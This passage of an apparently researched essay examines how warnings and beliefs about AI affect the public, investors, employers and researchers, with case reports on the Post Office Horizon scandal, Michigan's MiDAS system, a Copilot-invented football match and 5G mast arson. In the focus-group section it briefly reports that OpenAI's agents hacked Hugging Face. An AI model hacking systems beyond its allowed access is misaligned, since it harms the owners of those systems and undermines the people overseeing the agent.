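| How people rated present harms after the extinction headlines | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
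|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The fall of 0.42, the only result that favours the distraction argument, narrowly missed significance. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, compared with 3,000 in the second.

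Ratings are a lenient test, because a reader can give both dangers the top score, while funders and legislators have to choose between them. Hoes states the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

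Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices and measured whether legislators clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar. Compared with an email that only described the think tank, one with a story raised engagement by 34% and one with expert information raised it by 28%. One story, according to Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

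None of the emails warned of extinction, so they can't show whether such a warning would draw attention away from a story like Williams's. Someone could test this by sending half the offices an extinction warning and then inviting all of them to a session on facial recognition.

### An hour at Harvard, and a real incident

An hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026 exposed its audience to much more alarm than five headlines would. The event was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave a short talk, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments.

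Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared 89 people's answers from before and after the event. The question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%.

Because people chose from seven ranges, the median could only stay the same or jump by a whole range, which makes the change look bigger than it was. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Those who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

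The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and the speaker was one of its two authors. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Even if the event did change minds, we can't tell from the survey whether the argument that persuaded the newcomers was a good one.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that a real incident persuades people more than the worries of famous people do. Engagious, a message-testing firm, held focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August. In the first script, the reason to worry was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script described how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, an incident most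 participants had never heard about. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

The firm also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. There was no control group, so we can't be sure that the incident made the difference. If it did, these people were responding to evidence, so it is hard to call their reaction a panic. In the first round, people supported specific safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

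### Which warnings make people want to act

Some campaigners think extinction is a bad subject for a campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

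The paper openly aims to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which had recommended talking about jobs and relationships in earlier research. They take extinction seriously and had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to come last, but they weren't neutral about which campaign would work.

This kind of test can only rank messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to call a senator. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth out of six. Jobs were the winning theme, but people in focus groups seldom saw them as a reason for political action. They cared a great deal about their jobs but thought it was up to them to retrain.

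A British trial suggests the same about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the trial, in which the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines people who had read about different harms, so it doesn't show whether those who read about extinction signed less often. This group also wanted to help campaigners, and titled its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

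If these results hold up, extinction warnings are ineffective at causing panic or starting a campaign.

### Warnings about disinformation

For years journalists and politicians have warned that false stories online are misleading whole countries. These warnings are the closest parallel to warnings about AI that researchers have tested, with the advantage that researchers can measure how many people see the false stories. The few studies that have done so found that they reach a limited audience and make up very little of what people read. A warning that leaves this out is probably exaggerated, at least in Western democracies. Countries at war, such as Ukraine, may be different.

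Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, analysed the answers of 1,790 Americans. One group read an alarmist article about disinformation. Another read a balanced article that cited the same studies, plus others showing that disinformation has limited reach and influence. A third group read nothing and rated the problem of disinformation at 5.6 out of 7.

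The alarmist article raised that rating by 0.17 points, and the balanced one lowered it by 0.81. The rating had less room to rise than to fall because most people were already worried.

The article also raised support for restricting speech by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. One statement people rated was that the government should restrict false information online even if this limits what people can freely publish. The margin of error ran from 0.01 to 0.38, so the true effect could be close to zero. The article had no clear effect on whether people would accept election results or on their support for democracy as a system.

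The balanced article reduced fear of disinformation by nearly five times as much as the alarmist article raised it, yet support for restrictions hardly moved. If fear drives that support, it should have fallen. Perhaps people base their views on free speech partly on other things and don't revise them as soon as they feel safer. Or perhaps the small rise after the alarmist article was due to chance.

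Warnings about deception can also turn people against AI in general. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) told some Americans how political campaigns use AI to deceive voters, for instance with faked videos of candidates. Of these, 38% agreed that all development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately, compared with 29% of people who had read nothing. This effect is larger than most in this field, and it came from a warning about a present harm that didn't mention extinction. But campaigns have used AI in this way, so the extra support for a ban didn't come from a false belief about what AI can do.

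### Satisfaction with democracy

The alarmist article also lowered Americans' satisfaction with how their democracy works, by 0.19 points out of 7. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call for more research on whether this result is robust, because it was only just statistically significant.

Another research team studied the same question over a longer period, surveying about 670 Americans eight times between September 2020 and January 2021, around the presidential election. When people came to think that misinformation was more widespread, or that it was swaying other voters more, their satisfaction with democracy tended to fall. Because the researchers compared each person's answers over time, lasting differences between people, such as education, can't explain this. But the events of those months might, since someone dismayed by the election could have become unhappy with democracy first and blamed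 misinformation afterwards.

To test whether believing that misinformation is widespread and persuasive makes people less satisfied with democracy, the team ran an experiment with 2,177 Americans in October 2022. Four groups each saw an infographic that described misinformation as either widespread or rare, and as either persuasive or not. A fifth group saw nothing. If the belief had this effect, the people who read that misinformation was rare and unpersuasive should have been the most satisfied. Instead, they were 0.38 points less satisfied than the people who saw nothing, the largest drop among the four infographic groups, although the differences among those groups could have been due to chance.

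So the experiment doesn't confirm what the panel seemed to show. Bringing up misinformation may make people gloomy about politics. Readers also trusted the reassuring infographic least, and it may have annoyed them. Another possible explanation is that the researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension check, but gave the check only to the groups that saw an infographic. The people left in those groups may have been less satisfied with democracy to begin with.

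In *Too Much Alarmism?*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues tested alarmist, balanced and reassuring messages on 2,300 people in Austria and 2,300 in the Czech Republic. They found no effect on satisfaction. Their results are preliminary, but the samples are large.

| Change in satisfaction with democracy | Alarming message | Balanced or reassuring message |
|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2022 | −0.19 | None |
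| United States, October 2022 | −0.26 | −0.38 |
| Austria and Czech Republic | No significant change | No significant change |

It is too early to say that alarm about disinformation makes people less satisfied with democracy, because the results are mixed. However, the European experiment found that the alarmist message increased polarisation compared with the other two, and that the balanced message made people more willing to speak up against false claims.

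A warning can also protect people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants read a general warning before they talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their opinions, and the warning helped them resist.

### From a survey answer to an action

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the warning, so they can't show how the effects change over time. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects to build up because people hear such warnings repeatedly. The effects could also fade as people forget what they read or get used to it.

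It is also hard to predict people's actions from their opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, talking to the persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

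The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect match. Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change their minds but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Hackenburg and colleagues compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, the message people rate as most compelling may not be the best one for a campaigner who wants them to act.

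The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but most of the signatures they produced came from people who did. If warnings about AI work the same way, they may most affect the quarter of American voters who already think extinction is likely but don't rank AI among their top issues. A warning could lead some of these voters to act without changing how anyone answers a poll.

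## Investors and employers who act on what AI is expected to do

On Monday 23 February 2026, American share prices fell sharply. The day before, the investment research firm Citrini Research had published a story online in which AI wrecks the economy by 2028, and many people blamed the story for the fall. If they were right, investors acted on a warning about AI within a day.

### The story

Citrini wrote *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* as a memo from June 2028. Its preface, which OODA Loop reproduces under the same title, calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction".

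In the story, AI agents become good enough to replace office workers. People who lose their jobs spend less, so companies' sales fall, and the companies replace more workers to save money. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) explains that this eventually brings down the financial system, because banks had lent to professionals on the assumption that they would earn good salaries for decades.

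In Citrini's scenario, AI also ruins companies that act as middlemen. The main example is the food delivery company DoorDash. AI lets any competent programmer build a rival app in weeks. Dozens do, and they win over DoorDash's drivers by giving them 90–95% of the delivery fee. By June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2%, up from 4.3% in January 2026, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

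When markets opened after the weekend, the Dow Jones fell 1.7%, the S&P 500 1% and the Nasdaq 1.1%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). DoorDash fell 6.6%, according to Asia Business Daily's *S&P 500 Index May Drop 38% in Two Years*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

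The economist Paul Krugman argued in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the story was bad economics. He accepted that AI might ruin some companies quickly, as streaming ruined video rental shops. But if AI makes deliveries cheaper, customers have more money to spend on other things, so total spending need not fall. He could think of no case in which a new technology caused a financial crisis by replacing an industry. Such a crisis might happen if the people who lost out were deep in debt and had to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs, but he saw no evidence of that.

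Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published its own rebuttal, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered for Fortune in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. According to the CHRO Association, Citadel argued, among other things, that replacing office workers as fast as Citrini imagined would take an enormous amount of computing power.

Investors could have sold without believing the story, though. If the slump would cut share prices by 38%, investors would only have to think it 2.7 percentage points more likely for prices to fall by 1% today. Someone who had never thought about such a slump, and decided after reading the story that it had a 3% chance, would have reason to pay a little less for shares, and it would be hard to show that they were wrong.

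Krugman also compared the sell-off to Orson Welles's 1938 Martian broadcast, and wrote that thousands of Americans had panicked, some fleeing their homes. The evidence for that panic is poor, and the evidence that Citrini's story moved the market needs the same scrutiny.

### What else happened that day

Investors had at least two other reasons to sell on 23 February. The Supreme Court had recently struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, and he had responded with new ones. The National's *US markets end lower amid revived tariff concerns and AI displacement fears* (2026) blamed the fall on both tariffs and AI.

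On the same Monday, Anthropic announced that Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that banks still use widely. IBM sells the large computers that run many of these programs. Its shares fell 13.2%, their steepest one-day drop since 2000, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Software shares had already been falling for weeks as Anthropic released other tools.

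Economists usually estimate the effect of news on a share price with an *event study*. They use several months of earlier prices to work out how the share normally moves with the market. Suppose DoorDash normally falls by 1.5% when the market falls by 1%. On a day when the market fell by 1%, it actually fell by 6.6%, which leaves 5.1 points that the market's fall doesn't explain. Economists call this the *abnormal return*.

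The 5.1 points would include the effect of anything else investors learned about DoorDash that day. They would also exclude any effect Citrini's story had on the whole market, because the calculation subtracts the market's fall. So an event study might suggest that the story hurt DoorDash, but it can't separate the story's contribution to the S&P 500's 1% fall from that of tariffs.

Researchers can reduce the effect of other news by averaging over many similar events, since unrelated news should roughly cancel out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) does this for releases of major AI models. Companies whose shares tend to move with a measure of AI use did better than other companies around the releases, though they gained much of their lead gradually at other times. Researchers can't use this method on Citrini's story, because it came out only once.

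An academic event study covers that week, but it is about Anthropic's COBOL news. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) compares two groups with seven software and infrastructure companies: eight companies, including IBM, that sell services for old computer systems, and sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies. The figures below are average abnormal returns over three trading days, relative to the software and infrastructure group.

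| Event at the centre of the three days | Sellers of services for old systems | Banks, insurers and payment companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: an earlier Anthropic announcement | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February: reaction to the COBOL news | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March: Anthropic's report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

Shares in the companies that had most to lose from the COBOL news fell most in February, which suggests that investors were thinking about what the tool could do. But the three days include 23 February, so the figures also reflect Citrini's story and the tariffs. The group is also so small that IBM's one-day fall alone lowers the group's average by about 1.6 points.

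The comparison group includes ServiceNow and Adobe, which Puck lists among the software companies that led Monday's decline. If Citrini's story pushed those shares down too, comparing other companies with them understates the story's effect.

The fall in bank shares is puzzling, because banks should gain if AI makes their old programs cheaper to replace. Citrini's warning about unpaid loans might explain the fall, but the shares fell slightly more around 5 March, when the story was no longer new.

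### What the sell-off cost

Prices recovered quickly. The S&P 500 rose 0.8% on Tuesday, after news of a $100 billion deal between Meta and the chipmaker AMD, and won back nearly three quarters of Monday's loss (Choe, 2026, *The AI love-hate trade roars*). It rose another 0.8% on Wednesday, which erased the rest of the loss (Choe, 2026, *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday’s spooked stock swoon*). By 3 November it stood at 7,573 (Financial News, 2026, *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?*), about 11% above its close on 23 February.

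Monday's sellers weren't necessarily mistaken, because they sold before the good news of the Meta deal. But the recovery shows that the damage was small. Someone who sold on Monday evening and bought back on Wednesday evening lost about 1.6%, and whoever was on the other side of those trades gained it. A fall in share prices harms the wider economy mainly when it lasts long enough to stop companies from raising money, or frightens people into spending less.

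Some observers still saw a danger in how easily the market had moved. Rupak Ghose, in a reply included in the CHRO Association's round-up, asked whether a newsletter that can sink a whole sector is now a bigger threat to market stability than AI itself. One day's market move, which has several competing explanations, is weak evidence for that.

### Employers who cut jobs in advance

People who lose their jobs because of a mistaken forecast suffer more than investors who lose 1% for two days. For *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed 1,006 executives around the world. According to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% said they had made low to moderate job cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Davenport and Srinivasan conclude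 that companies are cutting jobs because of what AI might soon do, rather than what it has already done.

A company that cuts jobs before AI can do the work isn't necessarily making a mistake. Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress more often than they have overestimated it, so cuts that were premature in January might have looked sensible by autumn. But a more capable model doesn't automatically make a company more productive. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of chief financial officers in which executives described gains that one researcher considered more wishful than real.

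Job cuts also don't seem to bring better results. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion (Angelo, 2026). About 80% of the companies had cut staff, but they were no more likely than the others to earn higher returns on their investment. This comparison could hide a real benefit, because struggling companies are more likely to cut jobs.

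In a Fortune article in August 2026, a researcher who studies how technology changes businesses gave one reason why the benefits might not appear. The researcher's work with colleagues found that layoffs and insecurity turn staff against AI, and that staff attitudes are one of the strongest predictors of productivity in companies that use it. People who think a tool will take their job have little reason to show their manager how to get the most out of it. On this account, employers who sack people to gain from AI lose some of that gain.

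Here too, the cause could run the other way. Staff probably like AI more where it works well, so high productivity could produce the good attitudes. A company could test this by telling staff in randomly chosen offices that nobody will lose a job to AI, then comparing how much work those offices and the others get done.

The Work Forward's description of these layoffs as a self-fulfilling prophecy is only half right. If enough employers cut jobs because they believe AI will eliminate them, the predicted job losses happen whether or not AI can do the work. But the layoffs do not make AI able to do the work. An insurer that lays off its claims staff too early still has claims to process, and will have to hire people again or keep its customers waiting.

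Mistaken layoffs could also start Citrini's chain of events, even if AI were not very capable. Krugman's reply to Citrini depends on AI making things cheaper, so that other people have more to spend. If companies sacked workers and AI did not make up for the lost work, prices would not fall and his reply would be weaker. But employers would have a strong reason to rehire before the damage spread far, because they would be losing business to competitors who had kept their staff.

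### Is AI the real reason?

An employer may blame AI for job cuts it would have made anyway, because "we are investing in AI" sounds better to shareholders than "we hired too many people" or "sales are down". Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* raises this objection, which fits Gartner's finding that many companies had cut staff whether or not they had adopted AI.

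The surveys also differ widely on how common such layoffs are. In October, Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs survey in which bankers said that only 11% of their corporate clients were linking layoffs to AI, rising to 31% among technology, media and communications companies. Three months later, Davenport and Srinivasan found that 60% of executives had cut jobs in anticipation of AI. Companies can't have changed that much in three months. Bankers may not know why their clients cut jobs, and executives answering a survey about AI may count any recent cut that AI might help the company cope with.

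If employers are only using AI as an excuse, their beliefs about AI did not cause these layoffs, because the workers would have lost their jobs whatever their employers thought of it. The public would then be the ones with a false belief, that AI was destroying far more jobs than it was. To find out whether AI is just an excuse, researchers would need to compare companies with similar sales and debts whose managers had different expectations of AI, which none of these surveys does.

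Tom's Hardware cites a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 99% of chief executives expected AI to lead to at least some job cuts within two years. Only 32% of executives thought their organisation was good at combining people's work with AI.

### Too much hope

Investors can also lose money by expecting too much of AI. Marco Annunziata, one of the economists in the CHRO Association's round-up, thinks investors are less afraid that AI will disrupt everything too fast than that it will earn money too slowly to justify what companies have spent on it.

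The Bank of England studied this risk in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. It estimated that the largest cloud computing companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Their debts and other commitments came to more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

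Borrowing spreads losses to people who never bet on AI. Suppose a company builds a $100 million data centre with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of borrowed money. If AI earns less than expected and the centre is worth only $70 million, the owners lose their $20 million and the lenders lose $10 million. The lenders might include pension funds and insurers, which may then have to sell other assets to cover the loss.

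The Bank called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It can be circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. A disappointment at either company then hurts both. Some of the commitments also don't appear in the companies' main accounts, so lenders can't easily tell how much a borrower already owes. As in the model of a bank run, unsure lenders might refuse to renew a loan to a sound company because they expect other lenders to refuse.

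The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that major share indices had by then fallen around 4–6% in three months because of worries about AI companies, and that the Bank still considered prices "stretched" on some measures. In one week of November, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered. The losses had not spread far to other markets, and the Bank judged that the British financial system had been resilient.

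The Bank said that the financing could come under strain if people lowered their expectations of AI revenue, but it did not say that those expectations were false. They could be too high even if AI does everything its makers promise. If a dozen companies offer equally good models, competition could push prices down so far that none of them can repay its loans. Investors who judged AI's capability correctly would still have been wrong about who would profit from it. In 2025, though, revenue at the leading AI companies grew faster than forecasters expected.

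Krugman's history of the last technology boom suggests this deserves more attention than Citrini's story. The boom of the 1990s caused a recession when it ended, not while the new technology was spreading. In February, Krugman saw no evidence that the people likely to lose from AI were deep in debt. The Bank's figures show heavy borrowing by a different group, the companies building AI.

### Leaving a field because of a true belief

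Some people change their plans because of what AI can actually do. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions, about 85% of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. Asked whether their chance of staying in academic mathematics had risen or fallen over the previous couple of months, 69.9% said it had fallen. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports that 9% said it had risen.

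These mathematicians had good reason to think AI could do research-level mathematics. An AI model had disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and OpenAI had announced ten more advances in August. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions, so their answers may understate how young mathematicians felt afterwards.

The survey probably also overstates the worry because the form spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, and people anxious about AI had more reason to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as an informal temperature check. The question about staying in mathematics didn't mention AI, so some people may have been thinking about funding or family. A lower chance of staying also doesn't mean that someone has quit. One respondent planned to ignore the problem for now and be ready to change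 careers later.

People can be right about what AI can do and still not know what will happen to their jobs. One respondent thought it equally plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI, or fewer. Another feared that a university would rather give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use than pay a postdoc $40,000 a year. If universities do that, or if students leave because they expect it, mathematics could lose people who might still have been useful.

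These people are not mistaken about what AI can do, so correcting false beliefs would not bring them back. Universities could keep more of them by promising posts and saying what they will look for when they hire, as several respondents asked. Others might leave anyway. One respondent wrote that they enjoyed "maximum AI" mathematics less than the work they were used to, and someone who leaves for that reason may be better off elsewhere.

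## Case reports: harm from trusting computers too much and from fearing technology

Share prices and job cuts depend on so many people's decisions that it is hard to trace a loss to one mistaken belief. Courts and public inquiries can trace harm more precisely because they can demand internal memos and question the people who wrote them. Sometimes they can show, step by step, how a belief about a technology ruined someone. But they can't show how often this happens, because they only examine cases where something may have gone wrong.

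### How Horizon made honest people look like thieves

In 1999 the British Post Office began moving its branch accounts onto Horizon, a computer system supplied by a company that later became part of Fujitsu. Horizon's failures show what can happen when an institution insists that its computer is right. They aren't evidence of what AI can do, because Horizon was ordinary accounting software with no AI in it.

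Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If a fault made that figure too high, the branch appeared to be short of money. In 2015, for example, a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a transfer of £8,000 when her screen froze. She kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

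Subpostmasters, who run branches for the Post Office, could not dispute a figure within the system. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), they had to make up any shortfall at the end of each trading period from their own money or their future pay. Some who couldn't afford this entered false figures to hide the shortfall. If auditors found the shortfall, the Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, might charge them with both theft and false accounting.

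Josephine Hamilton faced one charge of theft and 14 of false accounting, although the Post Office's own investigator had reported no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting. The Post Office dropped the theft charge in return for repayment of £36,644, but told her it would not accept a plea that blamed the computer. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others.

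### The presumption that computers work

Under a 1984 act, anyone who relied on a computer's records in an English court had to show that the machine had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been. The side relying on the computer must then prove that it was.

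The Post Office had supported the change. Its lawyers complained that the old rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*.

A village shopkeeper would have struggled to find evidence to rebut the presumption, because Fujitsu held the records of known faults and a log of every key that branch staff pressed. The Post Office had a contractual right to obtain this information, but the Court of Appeal knew of no case among the 42 before it in which the Post Office had disclosed the fault records. The court concluded that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof, because defendants had to show that no money was missing, without seeing the material that might have helped them.

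It is less clear how much the law contributed to this. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the Post Office Scandal website, says that as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. The Justice Gap, a law magazine, accepts that the 1999 change made prosecutions easier but points out that admitting a record as evidence doesn't prove it accurate. Defence lawyers could still challenge Horizon, but they had little evidence to use while the Post Office withheld the fault records.

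The presumption that computers are reliable still stood in March 2026, when members of the House of Lords tried to change it. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron warns that the presumption makes even less sense now that AI systems invent facts. An engineer with the logs can usually trace an accounting program's error to a fault, but a language model may produce a false statement with no comparable fault to find.

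### What the inquiry found

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people on evidence from Horizon. Another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. Thousands more had to repay losses that didn't exist, and some lost their businesses or went bankrupt. Families of 13 people who died by suicide attributed the deaths to Horizon's false shortfalls. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, could not establish whether Horizon caused the deaths but considered it a real possibility.

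By 30 September 2026, Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, reports, the compensation schemes had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people.

Some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon's launch that it could produce false figures. Williams found that some Post Office employees also knew, or should have known, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The Court of Appeal did not decide whether the people behind the prosecutions trusted Horizon or were hiding their doubts.

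That makes Horizon an awkward example of overtrust, because some of the people responsible may have been dishonest rather than mistaken. But the false assurances about Horizon did harm because judges and juries believed them. In the cases that the Court of Appeal overturned, the only evidence that money was missing was Horizon's figures. The belief was false, the courts acted on it, and without it there would have been no case to answer. Few of the other examples meet all three conditions so clearly. The three other appeals failed because the court decided that those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon being reliable.

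Computer Weekly reports that before Horizon, an average of six subpostmasters or staff were convicted each year, and that the rate then rose by 766%, which implies about 52 a year. This gave the Post Office good reason to check whether Horizon was faulty, though the rise alone didn't prove a fault, because a better accounting system might also catch more thieves.

Instead, managers treated the convictions as evidence for Horizon. An internal report in 2010 cited successful prosecutions in the system's favour. It also warned that all the Post Office's prosecutions would have to stop if an independent review made it appear to doubt Horizon. Each conviction made the system look accurate, which made the next conviction easier, though the belief in Horizon never made itself true as the rumour about Merton's bank did.

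Nobody has yet faced trial over the scandal. Police say they have interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout* reports that the Post Office still uses a version of Horizon and has extended its contract to March 2027.

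### Fraud findings without a human check

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million system, to decide automatically whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. It also ran the system on claims from the previous six years. The agency made tens of thousands of false accusations in less than two years. MiDAS added large penalties to its fraud findings, and the state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person check those findings, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

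Most of the accusations were wrong, but published figures for the error rate differ. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that an initial state review of more than 50,000 cases found an error rate of 93%. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* says that the 93% covers only findings that no human had reviewed. The second description fits better with the agency's later "top to bottom" review, which reversed 85% of all the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

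| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 93% | Errors among fraud findings that no human had reviewed |
| 85% | Accusations reversed in the full review of 62,784 cases |
| 49,910 | People whom those cases involved |
| About 40,000 | People wrongly accused |
| $20.8 million | Refunds that the agency announced in 2017 |
| $20 million | Later settlement of a class action by about 3,200 people |

The estimate of 40,000 comes from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) and is consistent with the full review, since 85% of 49,910 people is about 42,000. The settlement is easy to confuse with the earlier refunds because the sums are similar. The State of Michigan (2022) announced the settlement to resolve claims that the agency had seized people's property without due process, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

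MiDAS comes closer than Horizon to Dennett's worry about machines with authority beyond their competence, because officials let it make the decision. They may not have thought hard about its accuracy. The Ford School says the state wanted the system to reduce fraud and bring in revenue, and an agency that collects penalties has less reason than its claimants to look for mistakes. Whatever officials believed, they acted as though the system needed no checking. Requiring someone to look at the evidence before accusing a claimant would probably have prevented many of the errors.

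### A football match that never happened

AI has already misled officials in a similar way. In October 2025 the authorities in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, after advice from West Midlands Police. The police intelligence included a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable first told MPs the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected himself, saying it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

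Copilot is built on language models, which can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, so the police had trusted it to do something it could not do reliably. Anyone who looked up West Ham's past matches could have found the error.

The invented match probably didn't cause the ban by itself. The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the force's case, and evidence that officers had favoured information that supported the ban (confirmation bias). The officers might well have recommended the ban without Copilot's mistake. So this case is good evidence that officials can overtrust AI, but weaker evidence that this changed what happened to the supporters.

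Harm from overtrust can also go unnoticed for a long time because its victims look guilty or unreasonable. Subpostmasters complained about Horizon from 2000, but the High Court did not confirm that they were right until 2019. People notice a burning phone mast immediately. Counting reported cases would therefore be a poor way to compare the harm from overtrust with the harm from fear.

### Burning phone masts

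In the spring of 2020, a claim spread in Britain that 5G, a new mobile phone technology, was causing Covid-19 or weakening people's resistance to it. Radio waves cannot create or carry a virus, and the disease was also spreading in places without 5G. People had already long blamed phone signals for illness, including headaches, although experiments comparing real and sham signals suggest that the signals don't cause the headaches.

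By early May the trade body Mobile UK had counted 77 masts that people had set on fire, many of which didn't carry 5G. People also abused or threatened telephone engineers in the street. Vodafone said one of the damaged masts served a temporary hospital in Birmingham, when many families could speak to sick relatives only by phone. In June a Liverpool court jailed a man for three years for burning a mast in nearby Kirkby. He had been reading about the supposed link between 5G and the virus.

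For *Pylons Ablaze* (2020), the psychologists Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 Britons about such beliefs. People who believed more strongly in the 5G theory tended to be angrier. Angrier people were more likely to think violence over 5G was justified and to say they might take part in similar violence. These links were strongest among the most paranoid participants.

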